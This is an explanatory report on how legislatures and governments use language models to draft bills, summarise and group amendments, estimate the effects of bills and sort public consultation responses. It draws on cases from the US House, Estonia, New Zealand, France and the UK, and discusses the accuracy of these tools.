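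The questions matter because a policy idea usually leaves choices open, and the sponsor may not have noticed them. Wade Ballou, who led the House's drafting office from 2016 to 2024, gave the example of a pot of money that could be a tax credit, a tax deduction, a tax exclusion or a grant. Suppose a member wants to help households insulate their homes and has $1,000 per household in mind. A deduction takes the $1,000 off taxable income, so a household taxed at 12% saves $120 and one taxed at 37% saves $370. A credit comes off the tax itself and is worth $1,000 to both, if they owe that much. A household that owes no income tax gets nothing from either, unless the bill makes the credit refundable. An exclusion only helps people who get the money from someone else, such as an employer, and would otherwise pay tax on it. A grant can reach everyone, but an agency has to run it and Congress has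 to fund it.

The text then has to fit existing law. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, which relays an August 2026 Politico investigation, gives the example of a bill that defines "state" as the 50 states, which can shut Washington, DC and tribal nations out of a federal programme. Another common fault in AI drafts is wrong references to existing statutes, which Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the drafting office, compares to software bugs.

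Drafting also teaches many congressional staff to read legislation, according to *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, 2025 testimony by the head of the Office of the Legislative Counsel. Staff who work on a bill with a lawyer can later tell their member whether the text does what the member wanted. Burke said the office's workload already leaves its lawyers too little time to work with staff this way.

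### What language models speed up

LLMs help most at the start of drafting, when a lawmaker has an idea but no text. Monique Priestley is a state representative in Vermont, where legislators have no offices or paid staff. She told McQue that she used a model to look at how other states protect the personal data they hold, and found a California law this way. She asked the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, about its work on the subject, then introduced a bill based on the California law. She also uses models to suggest revisions to draft provisions, and has another person check the result. A legislator with a large staff would gain less from this.

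Models can also draft text to fit a known rule. In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, published a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts prepared with a tool nicknamed the "Byrd Bot", according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026). The tool generates text meant to satisfy the Senate's Byrd Rule, which requires every provision in a certain kind of budget bill to affect the budget. Bills that comply need a simple majority rather than 60 votes.

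Wrong references should be the easiest error to fix, because ordinary software can look up every section a bill cites. An undecided policy is harder to fix. If the sponsor has not chosen between a credit and a grant, a better model may only make a more plausible guess, which the sponsor is less likely to notice. TaxProf Blog suggests using AI in a back-and-forth instead of as the only step between an idea and a bill. For example, before drafting anything, a model could ask a member's staff questions like Hussey's, and the staff could send the lawyers their answers with the draft.

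### Can models write new law?

In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had models draft a constitution for an imaginary community of AI agents, a task with no direct precedent. In each session, a single model played six or seven characters, such as an idealist, a pragmatist and a libertarian, who debated in five phases and voted on each clause. Six families of models produced 40 constitutions with 627 clauses in total.

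To measure how new the clauses were, Ricaud and Galushko converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated its distance from passages in human constitutions and digital-rights law. Only a small share of clauses were very far from either body of law. Most adapted a familiar right to machines. For example, the privacy of the home became an encrypted computing space that only the agent controls. The models did worse when a new situation changed the underlying problem. Several drafts mentioned an AI's ability to modify itself, but they treated it like human learning and did not develop the idea.

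Human lawmakers also borrow heavily, as Ricaud and Galushko point out, so recombining old law should hardly disqualify a model. Parliaments should perhaps worry more about the differences between models. Half of the clauses written by Z-AI's models concerned freedom of thought and expression, compared with 12% for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. Two legislators who took the same idea to different chatbots could therefore get quite different bills. The models also tended to leave out things that the prompt had not mentioned, including provisions about humans.

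Ricaud and Galushko conclude that such systems can assist human lawmakers but should not work alone. Their experiment included no sponsor to question and no existing laws to amend, so it tested invention more than everyday drafting. The best evidence on everyday drafting comes from the people who receive AI-written bills.

### The US House's drafting office

The House Office of the Legislative Counsel had a heavy workload before AI arrived. In the Congress of 2023 and 2024, it prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three for each of the 10,564 that members introduced, and 21,484 amendments. The office had 68 lawyers in 2024, so each prepared roughly seven documents a week for two years. Some bills are very long. The 2025 defence bill was 1,008 pages when it left committee, received more than 1,387 proposed amendments, and was 1,484 pages when it passed the House.

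In the first 60 days of the next Congress, which began in January 2025, the office received 5,623 requests for legislation, up 72% from 3,271 in the same period two years earlier. The 72% figure has since appeared in coverage of AI-written bills, but Burke's testimony does not attribute the rise to AI. It presents the rise as part of a trend over several Congresses and mentions AI only as something the office is trying to understand.

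The jump also faded. In newer testimony from March 2026, cited by The Next Web, Burke reported 23,239 requests over the first 13 months, 5.7% more than the 21,979 in the same part of the previous Congress. Subtracting the first 60 days leaves 17,616 and 18,708, so the office received about 6% fewer requests than before over the other eleven months, when AI use was presumably growing.

The number of lawyers in the office grew from 47 in 2018 to 73 in April 2025. Their average experience fell from 15.5 years to 12.1, and the share with less than ten years' service rose from 40% to 56%, but their combined experience rose from about 730 years to about 880. Burke still describes a "training bottleneck", because the experts in each area of law have to teach the newcomers as well as draft.

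AI seems to affect this office mainly by changing how long each draft takes. Politico's Owen Dahlkamp interviewed eight current and former officials who work or have worked with the office. One, who had advised it on technology, said that its lawyers spend longer repairing AI-drafted bills than they would spend writing them from scratch. This is one anonymous person's judgement, but Burke's March testimony makes it more credible. Burke wrote that text from outside the office, whether written by a human or a computer, often takes significantly longer to review and revise, and that the office was preparing for AI to add to its workload.

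Repair could be slow because a lawyer who receives ten finished pages, unlike one who drafts a bill after talking to the sponsor, does not know what each clause is for. The lawyer has to work out which words reflect the sponsor's wishes and which ones the model added to fill a gap, and then has to ask Hussey's questions anyway, often of a staffer who thought the bill was done.

Decker's *Who Uses AI in Congress?* examines whether members who use AI introduce more bills. Decker ran all the bills and the entire Congressional Record from the last two Congresses through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. About a quarter of the documents submitted to the Record in the latest three months appeared to be AI-generated. Yet members who used AI did not introduce more bills, after Decker adjusted for how productive they already were, and the policies in their bills were no different. This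 fits the office's own 13-month figures. However, Decker could check only bills that members introduced, which leaves out about two-thirds of those the office prepares, and the office's lawyers may have rewritten the AI's sentences before the bills were introduced.

According to Politico, no bill that either chamber has voted on has turned out to be entirely AI-written. The office's lawyers are a major reason to expect that to continue, but they don't review every text closely. In 2025 the office opened a "formatting only" track, which lays out a client's proposed text as a bill without legal review. This sensibly frees lawyers for clients who want their advice, but it also means that a member could introduce an AI-written bill that no lawyer has read. Priestley said policy staff in the states had a similar worry, that a lobbyist's AI-written amendment might go straight to a committee chair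 and into a bill, though she knew of no case.

### Why faster writing can lengthen the wait

Suppose an office has ten lawyers who each spend 40 hours a week reviewing drafts, or 400 hours in total. It receives 100 drafts a week and each takes four hours to review, so the lawyers have just enough time. Then the office's clients get a tool that writes bills quickly. They send 170 drafts a week, and each takes five hours because the lawyers have to untangle it.

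| Drafts per week | Hours per draft | Hours needed | Drafts finished per week | Wait for a new draft after ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 100 | None |
| 170 | 4 | 680 | 100 | 7 weeks |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 80 | 2.5 weeks |
| 170 | 5 | 850 | 80 | 11.25 weeks |

With both changes, the office needs 850 hours a week and has 400. It finishes fewer bills than it did before anyone had the tool, and a draft that arrives after ten weeks waits nearly three months. Some members would probably wait longer than others. Burke mentions that a team's backlog of bills for introduction grows when the team is busy with a committee markup, so members without a committee chair's backing may wait longest.

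The House's figures are much milder than these. Its office grew from 68 lawyers in 2024 to 78 in the first session of the current Congress, a rise of 15%, while requests rose by 5.7%. If the new lawyers were as fast as the old ones, reviews could take about 8% longer on average without the office falling further behind. If an AI draft takes 25% longer to review, as in the table, AI drafts would use up that margin once they made up about a third of requests. The real margin is smaller because new lawyers are slower and take up their trainers' time.

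The office could also shorten the queue by cutting the time per draft. The ten lawyers could keep up with 170 drafts a week if each review took no more than 2 hours and 21 minutes. A page of answers from the sponsor might speed up reviews, and so might better tools for the lawyers. Charlotte Lee, who helped design the software that the House uses to compare bills with existing law, called it incongruous that members and interest groups can write with AI while the lawyers can't use commercial AI products. By March 2026, though, the office had set up a group to evaluate Microsoft Copilot for tasks such as legal research.

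### New Zealand's explanatory notes

New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, tried giving an LLM to its drafters instead of their clients. Its bills come with explanatory notes that describe in plainer words what each clause is meant to do. These notes are laborious to write for a bill that amends an older law, because the drafter has to compare each change with the original. During a six-month research programme, the office and the technology company Catalyst built a prototype that writes a first draft of the notes, according to an Apolitical case study.

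Ordinary software handled the structure of the documents, which the office already stored in a machine-readable form, and the model only wrote the summaries. The model did poorly when given the whole text of larger and more complex bills, and far better when given one clause at a time. The team tested models with between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). According to Catalyst's *NZ Parliamentary Counsel Office explores legislative drafting with AI*, the team then trained one of the small models further on 200 examples of New Zealand legislation.

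The larger models wrote better notes, but they cost more and their mistakes were harder to catch. People tend to trust fluent text, so Catalyst let drafters compare several versions of a note. The most polished model may therefore not give an office the most reliable notes if drafters check its work less carefully. The models in this test were small even at the time, and nobody has yet repeated it with a leading model.

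The work stopped at the prototype, and the office did not measure any time savings. Andy Neale, its deputy chief executive for digital services, has suggested that halving the time needed for a note would count as a success. But the arrangement has a clear advantage over AI-written bills, because the drafter who wrote the clause knows what it is supposed to do and can quickly tell whether the note is right. If the model misreads the clause, that may be a useful warning that other readers will too.

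### Estonia's missing word

In December 2025 Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, voted to lower the tax on remote gambling in steps from 6% to 4%. The law for 2026 mentioned games of skill but not games of chance, so online casinos owed no tax.

In ERR News' *Finance minister, Eesti 200 MP blame officials for online casino tax mixup*, Tanel Tein, the lawmaker who led the bill, says a finance ministry comment in September unnecessarily added the words "skill games". By his account, a correction in November removed them, but the version for second reading put them back, and parliament passed it. The finance minister, Jürgen Ligi, blamed parliament and said such a mistake was more likely because the bill had skipped the usual rounds of approval.

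The mistake cost about €2 million a month. The Riigikogu corrected the law in February. SBC News' *Estonia adopts rapid-fire changes to fix iGaming tax loophole* (2026) put the amount at risk at around €4 million, which fits a gap of two months. SBC News (2026) later reported that the state replaced the culture funding lost from the tax and encouraged casinos to pay voluntarily.

Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, gave the old law and the amendment to Claude and Gemini and asked whether there were any inconsistencies. Both found the problem immediately, according to *From Slip-Up to Solution*. Ilves knew there was an error but did not tell the models what it was. He then spent three or four hours building Apsakaleidja, a website that uses AI to check every draft bill in the Riigikogu. The prime minister shared it within two hours of its launch, and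 officials told Ilves they had used it to find and correct mistakes in bills they were working on.

A check like this takes a few minutes of machine time and could save a legislature weeks of repair. But the first version of Apsakaleidja read only the draft bill, whereas Ilves's original test had also included the existing law, so the tool might have missed the error that inspired it. Simply comparing the November text with the second-reading text, without AI, would have shown that the words had come back.

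False alarms could also use up the time saved. Ilves admitted that some of the warnings marked "high risk" were very pedantic. If a lawyer needs six minutes to dismiss each of 20 warnings on a bill, the review takes two hours longer. Before a parliament relies on a checker, it should plant known errors in old bills and count both the errors the tool finds and the warnings that waste a lawyer's time. Coglianese, a law professor whom McQue interviewed, suggests giving trained people the same task and comparing the results.

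The check also can't settle who is responsible. An expert interviewed in ERR News' *Expert* said the finance committee should have reviewed the text thoroughly, but that the parliament's administrative office must ensure bills are properly prepared, since members have a right to propose laws and don't need to know how to draft them. Even a perfectly drafted law can still fail. Supporters of the gambling bill expected lower taxes to attract more online casinos, but by June 2026 no new ones had entered the market.

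### Adoption in state legislatures

In the United States, many state legislative staff use AI without formal rules. A survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures found that 44% of staff used it in 2025, up from 20% in 2024. The share of offices with a formal policy rose only from 20% to 23.5%, as McNally reports in *A State of the Art Welcome*. Will Clark of the National Conference thinks actual use is higher because some people won't admit to it. The usage figures cover every kind of use, from emails to research, so they don't measure how many staff draft bills with AI.

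Idaho's Legislative Services Office issued guidance in April 2026 that bars staff from using AI for a task if they cannot remove confidential information from the prompt. In one worked example, staff use ChatGPT to summarise a budget bill, then check every figure and statement by hand. Washington's legislature is rewriting its AI policy, partly to decide whether staff prompts are public records. A California lawmaker wants to go further and stop the use of AI to write the state's laws, according to WCBE's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026).

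A ban would be hard to enforce where nobody records the use of AI. In Britain, staff in the House of Commons office that helps members draft bills and amendments have access to Copilot. When asked in April 2026 whether these staff had used AI for this work, Smith (2026) replied in *Legislative Drafting*, on behalf of the House of Commons Commission, that nobody keeps a record. The member who presents a bill is responsible for it whether or not AI was used to draft it.

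### Drafting by executives

Executives can adopt these tools faster than legislatures because one person can order their use. In July 2025 Glenn Youngkin, then governor of Virginia, told all state agencies to use an AI system from Vulcan Technologies to look for rules to streamline, as part of an effort to cut regulation by a third. The US Department of Transportation plans to use Google's Gemini to help write regulations, including the text that explains a rule, according to ProPublica reporting cited in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

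Congress has to notice an agency's rule and act if it objects, because agency rules do not pass through the House's drafting office or wait for floor time. Suppose a legislative committee can examine ten new rules a month, and AI lets the agencies it oversees write twenty instead of ten. The committee has the same powers as before, but half the rules now take effect without its scrutiny. This would be a form of bypassing even if the agencies didn't intend it.

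Courts offer some protection. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Stokel-Walker that a judge can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if an agency has not followed the required procedures. An agency that explains a rule poorly may therefore lose the time it saved. But a court acts only after somebody sues, and it decides whether the rule is lawful, not whether the legislature would have wanted it.

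In Britain the executive has an advantage with bills as well. The government's own lawyers draft its bills, and departments generally write the secondary legislation, the detailed rules made under an existing act. Members who want to propose alternatives depend on a small parliamentary office. AI could narrow this gap, since a backbencher or a Vermont legislator with no staff has more to gain from a competent assistant than a minister with a department. But it will do so only if members can get their drafts checked, and ministers have far more lawyers for that.

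## Analysing bills and amendments in committee

A committee that receives a bill has to work out what the bill changes in existing law, how the proposed amendments fit together, whom it affects and what it costs. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that congressional committees have roughly 40% fewer staff than in 1980, and that the in-house expertise of Congress's research, audit and budget offices has shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s. Software can do part of the analysis, but the four tasks need different kinds.

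### What a bill changes in existing law

Suppose a bill would strike "30 days" from section 12(b) of the Housing Benefits Act and insert "10 days". A reader who doesn't have the act open can't tell what the time limit applies to. The US House's Comparative Print Suite finds the section, makes the edit and shows the old and new wording together, so the reader can see that tenants would have ten days to appeal instead of thirty.

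All House staff can use the Comparative Print Suite to compare two versions of a bill, according to the Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Suite* (2026). More than 400 have the edition that shows changes to current law, and access to it requires an online course. That is roughly one person for each of the 435 members, before counting the committees. About 70 Senate staff also have it through a pilot, and Senate surveys found strong demand for more.

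The main advantage of such a tool is that it gives consistent results and programmers can debug it, as the Congressional Data Coalition's *AI, Parliamentary Modernization, and the Legislative Plumbing of Democracy* argues. If it puts an edit in the wrong place, a programmer can find the step that failed, fix it and rerun old bills to check that nothing else broke. The House's drafting lawyers had the tool before other staff did and checked its accuracy, according to Roll Call's *Confused by Congress bills* (2019). An update could still change a result, because the suite uses language-processing software that the Clerk's office keeps refining.

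The suite doesn't explain anything, though. An LLM that reads the same bill could point out that tenants in hospital would probably miss the new deadline, or that a second act takes its deadline from the first. It could also describe an exemption for disabled tenants that the bill doesn't contain. Repeating the request might produce a different answer, and there is no single line of code to correct when the answer is wrong.

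A committee could use the comparison to check the model's explanation. Staff would number every change in the comparison and require the model to cite those numbers. If a number is never cited, the model has left out that change, and any claim without a number may be invented. A lawyer would still have to judge whether the model has explained each change correctly, but would at least know that the change exists.

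### The Congressional Research Service's test

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), Congress's non-partisan research arm, writes public summaries of bills. By May 2026 members had introduced more than 14,000 bills in the current Congress, and CRS had 12 people to summarise them, according to FedScoop's *Acting Librarian of Congress seeks funding boost for enterprise AI platform*, which works out to over 1,100 bills per person.

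The Congressional Research Service (CRS) spent two years testing how well six AI models could summarise about 1,000 bills. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee in June that fewer than 3% of the results met CRS's standards (FedScoop, *CRS tried to use AI*, 2026). Legis1, a legislative data company, puts the number of summaries at 3,000, which would mean fewer than 90 passed.

This is a poor result, but it reflects more than factual errors. The standards were accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, so an accurate summary could fail for focusing on the wrong provisions. Some of the models must also have been well behind the latest ones by the time Donfried testified. CRS planned to spend all of fiscal year 2027 comparing five products, including ChatGPT and Claude, which should give more useful results.

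In the meantime, CRS has split the job into steps to see which ones AI can do. One of the first is identifying bills heading for a floor vote so that analysts can summarise those first, as Donfried explains in the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*. This seems sensible, because analysts can check the floor schedule and add any bill the software misses.

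CRS belongs to the Library of Congress, which has asked for $5.4 million to build its own AI platform. Newlen (2026) says in *Fiscal 2027 Budget Request* that the platform would start with two services, one for CRS's legislative data and one for the library's catalogue. The library wants to train models on its own data and use confidential material safely. Members ask CRS questions in confidence, so its analysts can't just paste a request into a public chatbot. In late June, Donfried was still describing what CRS would do if it received the money, so the platform had no results to judge.

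Some congressional offices already use AI to summarise legislation. Representative Keith Self's staff built an AI tool that summarises newly introduced bills, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*. FedScoop reports that an amendment summary from Representative Anna Paulina Luna reached the House Rules Committee with the words "Claude responded" still in it. In September, McDaniel (2026) reported in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices have chatbots but no authorisation for more advanced AI tools. CRS's strict standard therefore applies only to what CRS publishes, and members may already be relying on summaries that nobody has tested.

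### Which amendments overlap or conflict

A committee has to find amendments that do the same thing, so that it can treat them alike, and pairs of amendments that can't both take effect. Several parliaments describe tools for this in *Use cases for AI in parliaments* (2025), a collection from the Inter-Parliamentary Union.

In the Italian Chamber of Deputies' design, software compares the meaning of each amendment with every other and lists those whose similarity passes a set threshold. Staff use the lists when drafting texts and writing the speeches that explain why an amendment is inadmissible. The Chamber expects some matches to be false, so a person has to check them. The Italian Senate describes tools that check texts against drafting rules and work out the order of votes, which matters because adopting one amendment can make the next one pointless.

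Brazil's Chamber of Deputies uses Ulysses, a suite it built, to sort amendments into groups by their meaning or their effect on the bill. Users can change the number of groups, or name the groups themselves and have the system assign amendments to them. A companion tool sends members' requests for drafting or research to the right team of experts. Staff approve its suggestions unless the model's score is above 90%, in which case the request goes out automatically. Skipping approval is fairly harmless there, because a team that gets the wrong request can pass it on.

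These documents describe how the systems should work and how their success would be measured, but they report no results. Italy's Chamber plans to track time saved and staff satisfaction, while Brazil's plans to measure how much feedback users give and inspect the groups on a chart. Neither plans to count how often the software groups amendments that do different things, which matters to members because an amendment in the wrong group could be overlooked. The public record of Italy's pilot of constitutional checks on amendments has the same gap. De Vrieze warns that many parliamentary pilots stay isolated or depend on one enthusiast.

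Wrong groupings are a danger in law. Palmirani, Bresciani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Report on AI in Parliamentary Context* that some algorithms treat "art. 3" and "art. 13" as almost identical, although the two articles may have nothing in common. They recommend that software also analyse the provisions that a text cites, and that parliaments combine machine learning with explicit legal rules. In the housing bill, an amendment that changes "10 days" to "5 days" and one that changes it to "60 days" differ by a single number, but the first shortens the period and the second lengthens it. An amendment that deletes the whole clause has the same effect as one that restores "30 days", although their wording is completely different.

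Fixed rules are better for finding direct conflicts. Software can record which words each amendment would replace and flag any two amendments that change the same words. *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts* (2016) measures change similarly, by counting the edits needed to turn one text into another. In an analysis of German bills, it counted an article as amended only if it had more than 25 edits, which filters out minor wording changes. A committee couldn't use that filter, because inserting the word "not" is only one edit but can reverse the meaning of a provision.

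Other conflicts are between provisions far apart in the text. One amendment might create an inspectorate in clause 4 while another removes its funding in clause 90. An LLM is more likely than a rule-based check to find this conflict, and a lawyer can confirm it by reading the two clauses.

### 1,387 amendments to one bill

According to Burke, members filed more than 1,387 amendments to the 2025 US defence bill, and the House adopted 338 of them, or about a quarter.

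Suppose a staff member needs ten minutes to read an amendment and work out what it does, and software sorts the 1,387 amendments into 400 groups. Staff could read one amendment from each group in full and spend two minutes checking that each of the other 987 belongs in its group. Suppose also that the software puts 5% of those 987 in the wrong group.

| Method | Staff time | Amendments left in the wrong group |
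|---|---|---|
| Read all 1,387 in full | 231 hours | None |
| Read one per group, check the rest | 100 hours | Few, if the checks work |
| Read one per group, skip the check | 67 hours | About 49 |

Based on these invented numbers, grouping could save more than half the reading. The check takes 33 hours, or about 40 minutes for each misplaced amendment. It is worthwhile because the House often votes on uncontroversial amendments in large packages, so a misplaced one could become part of the bill without anyone having read it.

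Somebody still has to decide which amendments reach the floor, which of five similar versions goes forward and under whose name, and whether each one is a good idea. Better software wouldn't shorten members' discussions, which would take another 33 hours if they spent only five minutes on each of the 400 groups.

Grouping similar amendments could also help against obstruction. *LLaMandement* (2024) notes that French legislators sometimes file enormous numbers of amendments to slow a bill down. The paper describes a model that summarises amendments for the French government, whose officials already look for similar ones so that ministers answer them consistently. A parliament without such a tool would again be slower than the executive it is supposed to check.

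### Whom a bill affects and what it costs

A simulator is the best tool for analysing changes to taxes and benefits. France's National Assembly has had its own simulation team, LexImpact, since 2020. Members need quick estimates for amendments during budget debates, and government estimates can take weeks, according to ModParl's *From Paris*. LexImpact's tools can be used in real time. They are built on open-source models such as OpenFisca, so outsiders can inspect and reproduce the results.

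A simulator of this kind contains the tax rules as code and data on a set of households. It calculates each household's tax under the old rules and the new ones, then multiplies the difference by the number of similar households in the country. Take an imaginary amendment that cuts the tax rate on income between €10,000 and €30,000 from 11% to 10%:

| Household income | Gain per household | Number of households | Cost to the state |
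|---|---|---|---|
| €8,000 | €0 | 2 million | €0 |
| €20,000 | €100 | 3 million | €300 million |
| €50,000 | €200 | 1 million | €200 million |

The amendment costs €500 million. The table also shows the sponsor, before the vote, that a cut meant for people on middle incomes gives twice as much to each household at the top. Anyone can check the sums by hand. Staff can check the whole program by running it on last year's law and seeing whether it reproduces last year's revenue.

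A calculation this simple assumes that people behave as before. Supporters of lower gambling taxes in Estonia were counting on new casinos to arrive, and a simulator couldn't have predicted that none would. An LLM might help by turning an amendment's wording into settings for the simulator, as long as a person confirms them, but it shouldn't produce the cost itself. *Les débats budgétaires* (Lombard, 2026) suggests using AI to cost adopted amendments live during French budget debates and to trace amendments that members file again after committee, but these are still ideas.

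Most bills aren't about taxes, and there is no simulator for a bill on facial recognition, for example. A committee can ask an LLM to list everyone the bill gives a right or a duty, or exposes to a penalty, and to cite the clause for each. Staff can check the cited clauses quickly, but that won't show them who is missing from the list. The people the bill affects are the most likely to notice omissions, so the committee should publish the list before the hearings and ask for corrections.

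### When a model guesses the reasons for a bill

A committee also wants to know why a provision is in a bill. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, tested how well models can infer this. They gave six models a description of the changes in each of 15 Romanian legislative proposals and asked for the most likely official justification. Each model answered five times per proposal, for 450 answers. Another model compared the answers with the real memoranda and scored them from 1 to 5.

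The three strongest models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5, scored 4.63 or 4.64 for overall closeness to the official reasoning. Three open models from Meta scored between 3.75 and 4.00. Proposals that implemented EU directives or changed procedures were the easiest, averaging 4.53 across all models. A proposal to earmark money for a particular religious institution averaged 3.93. In such cases the models wrote plausible reasons from general templates, because they lacked information about the politics behind the bill.

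That gap of 0.6 is larger than it looks, because the judge never gave a score below 3. But the judge also tended to score longer answers higher, and the strongest models wrote the longest ones, so their lead may be partly due to length. Fifteen proposals is also a small sample. An official memorandum contains the reasons a government is willing to publish, so even a perfect score wouldn't mean that a model had found the real motive.

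Haiku's errors are the most worrying for a committee. It scored 4.45 for covering the right arguments but only 4.09 for getting facts right, and its mistakes included invented article numbers and wrong dates. Lucau and Voicu call this a "competence trap" because the answer has the structure and vocabulary of an expert memo, so a busy reader has little reason to check the details. Newer models linked to a database of statutes should invent fewer article numbers, but they can't look up a reason that nobody has written down.

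None of the 15 proposals concerned a new technology, but the same pattern would be a serious risk in bills that do. A model might easily handle a national law that carries out an existing EU rule on AI, because the EU has already published its reasons. It would have no such reasons to draw on when a legislature is the first to regulate something. Ricaud and Galushko's constitution-writing models had similar trouble with new problems.

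A committee could miss a problem like the loophole for companies with no revenue in the first draft of the FRONTIER Act. Revenue thresholds are common in business regulation, usually to spare small firms. A model asked to explain the threshold in this bill could easily have given that reason, and it would have sounded right. But an AI developer can raise billions from investors before it sells anything. To catch the problem, someone on the committee has to know that, or the committee has to leave time for someone outside to point it out.

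## Reading thousands of public submissions

People outside government usually comment on a proposal through a public consultation, a formal invitation to respond before anyone decides on it. The UK government runs about 600 of these a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). Civil servants spend hundreds of thousands of hours sorting the responses, or departments pay contractors to do it, and this work delays the policy.

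The incubator, a team inside the government, built a tool called Consult to shorten that wait. It sorts free-text responses by the points they make, which is called theme analysis.

### The steps of theme analysis

A team working by hand reads some of the responses and lists the themes it finds, then reads every response and marks which themes each one mentions. The AI tool Consult follows much the same order, according to *Consult*, the public record of the tool from the science department, DSIT.

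The first step is to find the themes. A language model labels each response as for or against the proposal and lists the topics raised in each batch of responses. It then merges the lists and rewords the topics in neutral terms. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the topics might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper".

Officials then add, edit or remove themes on the list. This step was mentally demanding in a Scottish trial, according to the incubator's *Insights* page. It is worth the effort because any point without a theme will be missed in every later step.

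Next, the model assigns each response to as many themes as apply and gives a reason. A dashboard shows how often each theme came up and lets officials open the original responses. People check a sample of the assignments against the text.

Finally, the published report should state what it leaves out. The UK government acknowledges on the outcome page of its *Digital Inclusion Action Plan* that the summary doesn't reflect every point respondents made. That is honest, but readers still can't tell which points are missing or why. It would help more to publish the themes that officials deleted or merged, and the number of responses that fitted no theme.

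### How accurate is Consult?

For the 2025 evaluation, 125 people checked 87,738 answers to a consultation on disability benefits. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines recall and precision. Suppose a reviewer gives a response themes A and C, and Consult gives it only A. Consult has found half of the reviewer's themes, so its recall is 0.5. Its one answer is right, so its precision is 1. The F1 score is

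2 / (1/0.5 + 1/1) = 0.67

On average, Consult's theme assignments scored 0.816 when compared with a reviewer's, while two reviewers' assignments scored 0.710 when compared with each other. The incubator concludes that the tool assigns themes at least as well as people do.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviewers saw Consult's answer first and edited it. They took a median of 19 seconds per response, so some may simply have accepted a plausible answer. The design also favours Consult. If two people each make a few changes to the same list, each edited list differs from the original by one set of changes but from the other edited list by two. Consult would do worse than the reviewers mainly if the reviewers kept making the same corrections.

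The government's figures for a review of the water industry have the same problem. Consult gave exactly the same themes as at least one of two groups of experts for 83% of responses, while the two groups agreed with each other on 55%, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*. This comparison favours Consult because matching either of two groups is easier than matching a particular one. According to the fairer figure in *Insights*, reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 64% to 69% of responses.

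If those are the rates for the two groups, both accepted Consult's answer on 64 + 69 − 83 = 50% of responses. So about 50 of the 55 percentage points of agreement between the experts came from both groups leaving the tool's answer unchanged.

In an earlier, smaller test, two policy advisers labelled 200 responses to each of three questions themselves, and a senior adviser supplied the reference answers. DSIT reports that the tool matched the senior adviser's themes 62% of the time, compared with 70–73% for the two advisers. The tool ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so a current model would probably do better. Repeating this kind of test would be more informative than asking people to edit the tool's answers again.

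Reviewers added 19,047 themes to Consult's answers on disability benefits and removed 6,498. The tool's mistakes were therefore mostly omissions, as were those in the summaries of European Parliament debates. The evaluation found no meaningful difference in the tool's accuracy between respondents with and without a disability.

### Time saved

Consult sorted the water review's responses in about two hours for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, enough time for about 4,200 answers at 19 seconds each.

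The Independent Water Commission (2025), which ran the review, received 50,114 responses. Four campaigns supplied 48,345 of them (96%), and only 1,605 came through the official website. The Commission's own experts individually read the long submissions from regulators, water companies and environmental groups. This division of labour seems sensible, since short answers to a campaign's survey are easier to sort than a regulator's evidence.

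The savings are smaller if officials still read every response. Consult found the main themes in 800 responses on digital inclusion faster, but officials still had to read them all to write the full report. The government hopes to save 75,000 days of work a year. By late 2026, Consult had supported 38 live consultations in ten departments, and all central departments should get access from 2027, according to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*.

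A saving on that scale probably depends on officials not reading every response. In May 2025 the UK government announced that it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials manually reviewing each response. DSIT acknowledges legal concerns about this, because officials have to read and consider responses properly. A court might accept officials reading a careful sample, but someone who sent in an unusual argument would want to know that a person had seen it.

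### Comparing a model's themes with a person's

The F1 score works only if the person and the model choose from the same list of themes. In *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis*, Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues (2026) let the people and the model each make their own list. Five people and GPT-5.4 sorted 903 answers to six questions from a survey of European PhD students.

The researchers compared the results with the Adjusted Rand Index, which ignores the names of the groups. Out of all possible pairs of answers, it counts those that both coders put in the same group or both put in different groups. It then corrects for the agreement expected by chance, so that random sorting scores about 0 and identical sorting scores 1.

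For example, suppose a person sorts six answers into two groups of three, and the model does the same except that it moves one answer into a group of its own. Six answers make 15 pairs. The person puts 6 pairs together, the model puts 4 together, and those 4 are all among the person's 6. Chance alone would produce an overlap of 6 × 4 / 15 = 1.6 pairs, and the most the formula allows is the average of 6 and 4, which is 5. The index is

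(4 − 1.6) / (5 − 1.6) = 0.71

The average between the people and GPT-5.4 was 0.61, a little worse than in this example. It ranged from 0.35 for a question on students' finances to 0.85 for one that invited any other comments. When both grouped their codes into broader themes, the average fell to 0.54.

Bergmann and colleagues also report a score of 0.68 for humans. This score compares each person's detailed codes with the same person's broader themes, so it doesn't measure agreement between two people. Only one person coded each question, so the study can't show whether a second person would have agreed with the first more than GPT-5.4 did. All five coders did say that the model's coding reflected their own and that they would support using it again.

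### When models disagree about the same comments

*When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 1,260 public comments about a US rule on the foods that shops must stock if they accept food stamps. All four models correctly told supporters from opponents 93% to 96% of the time on 150 comments that the researchers had labelled.

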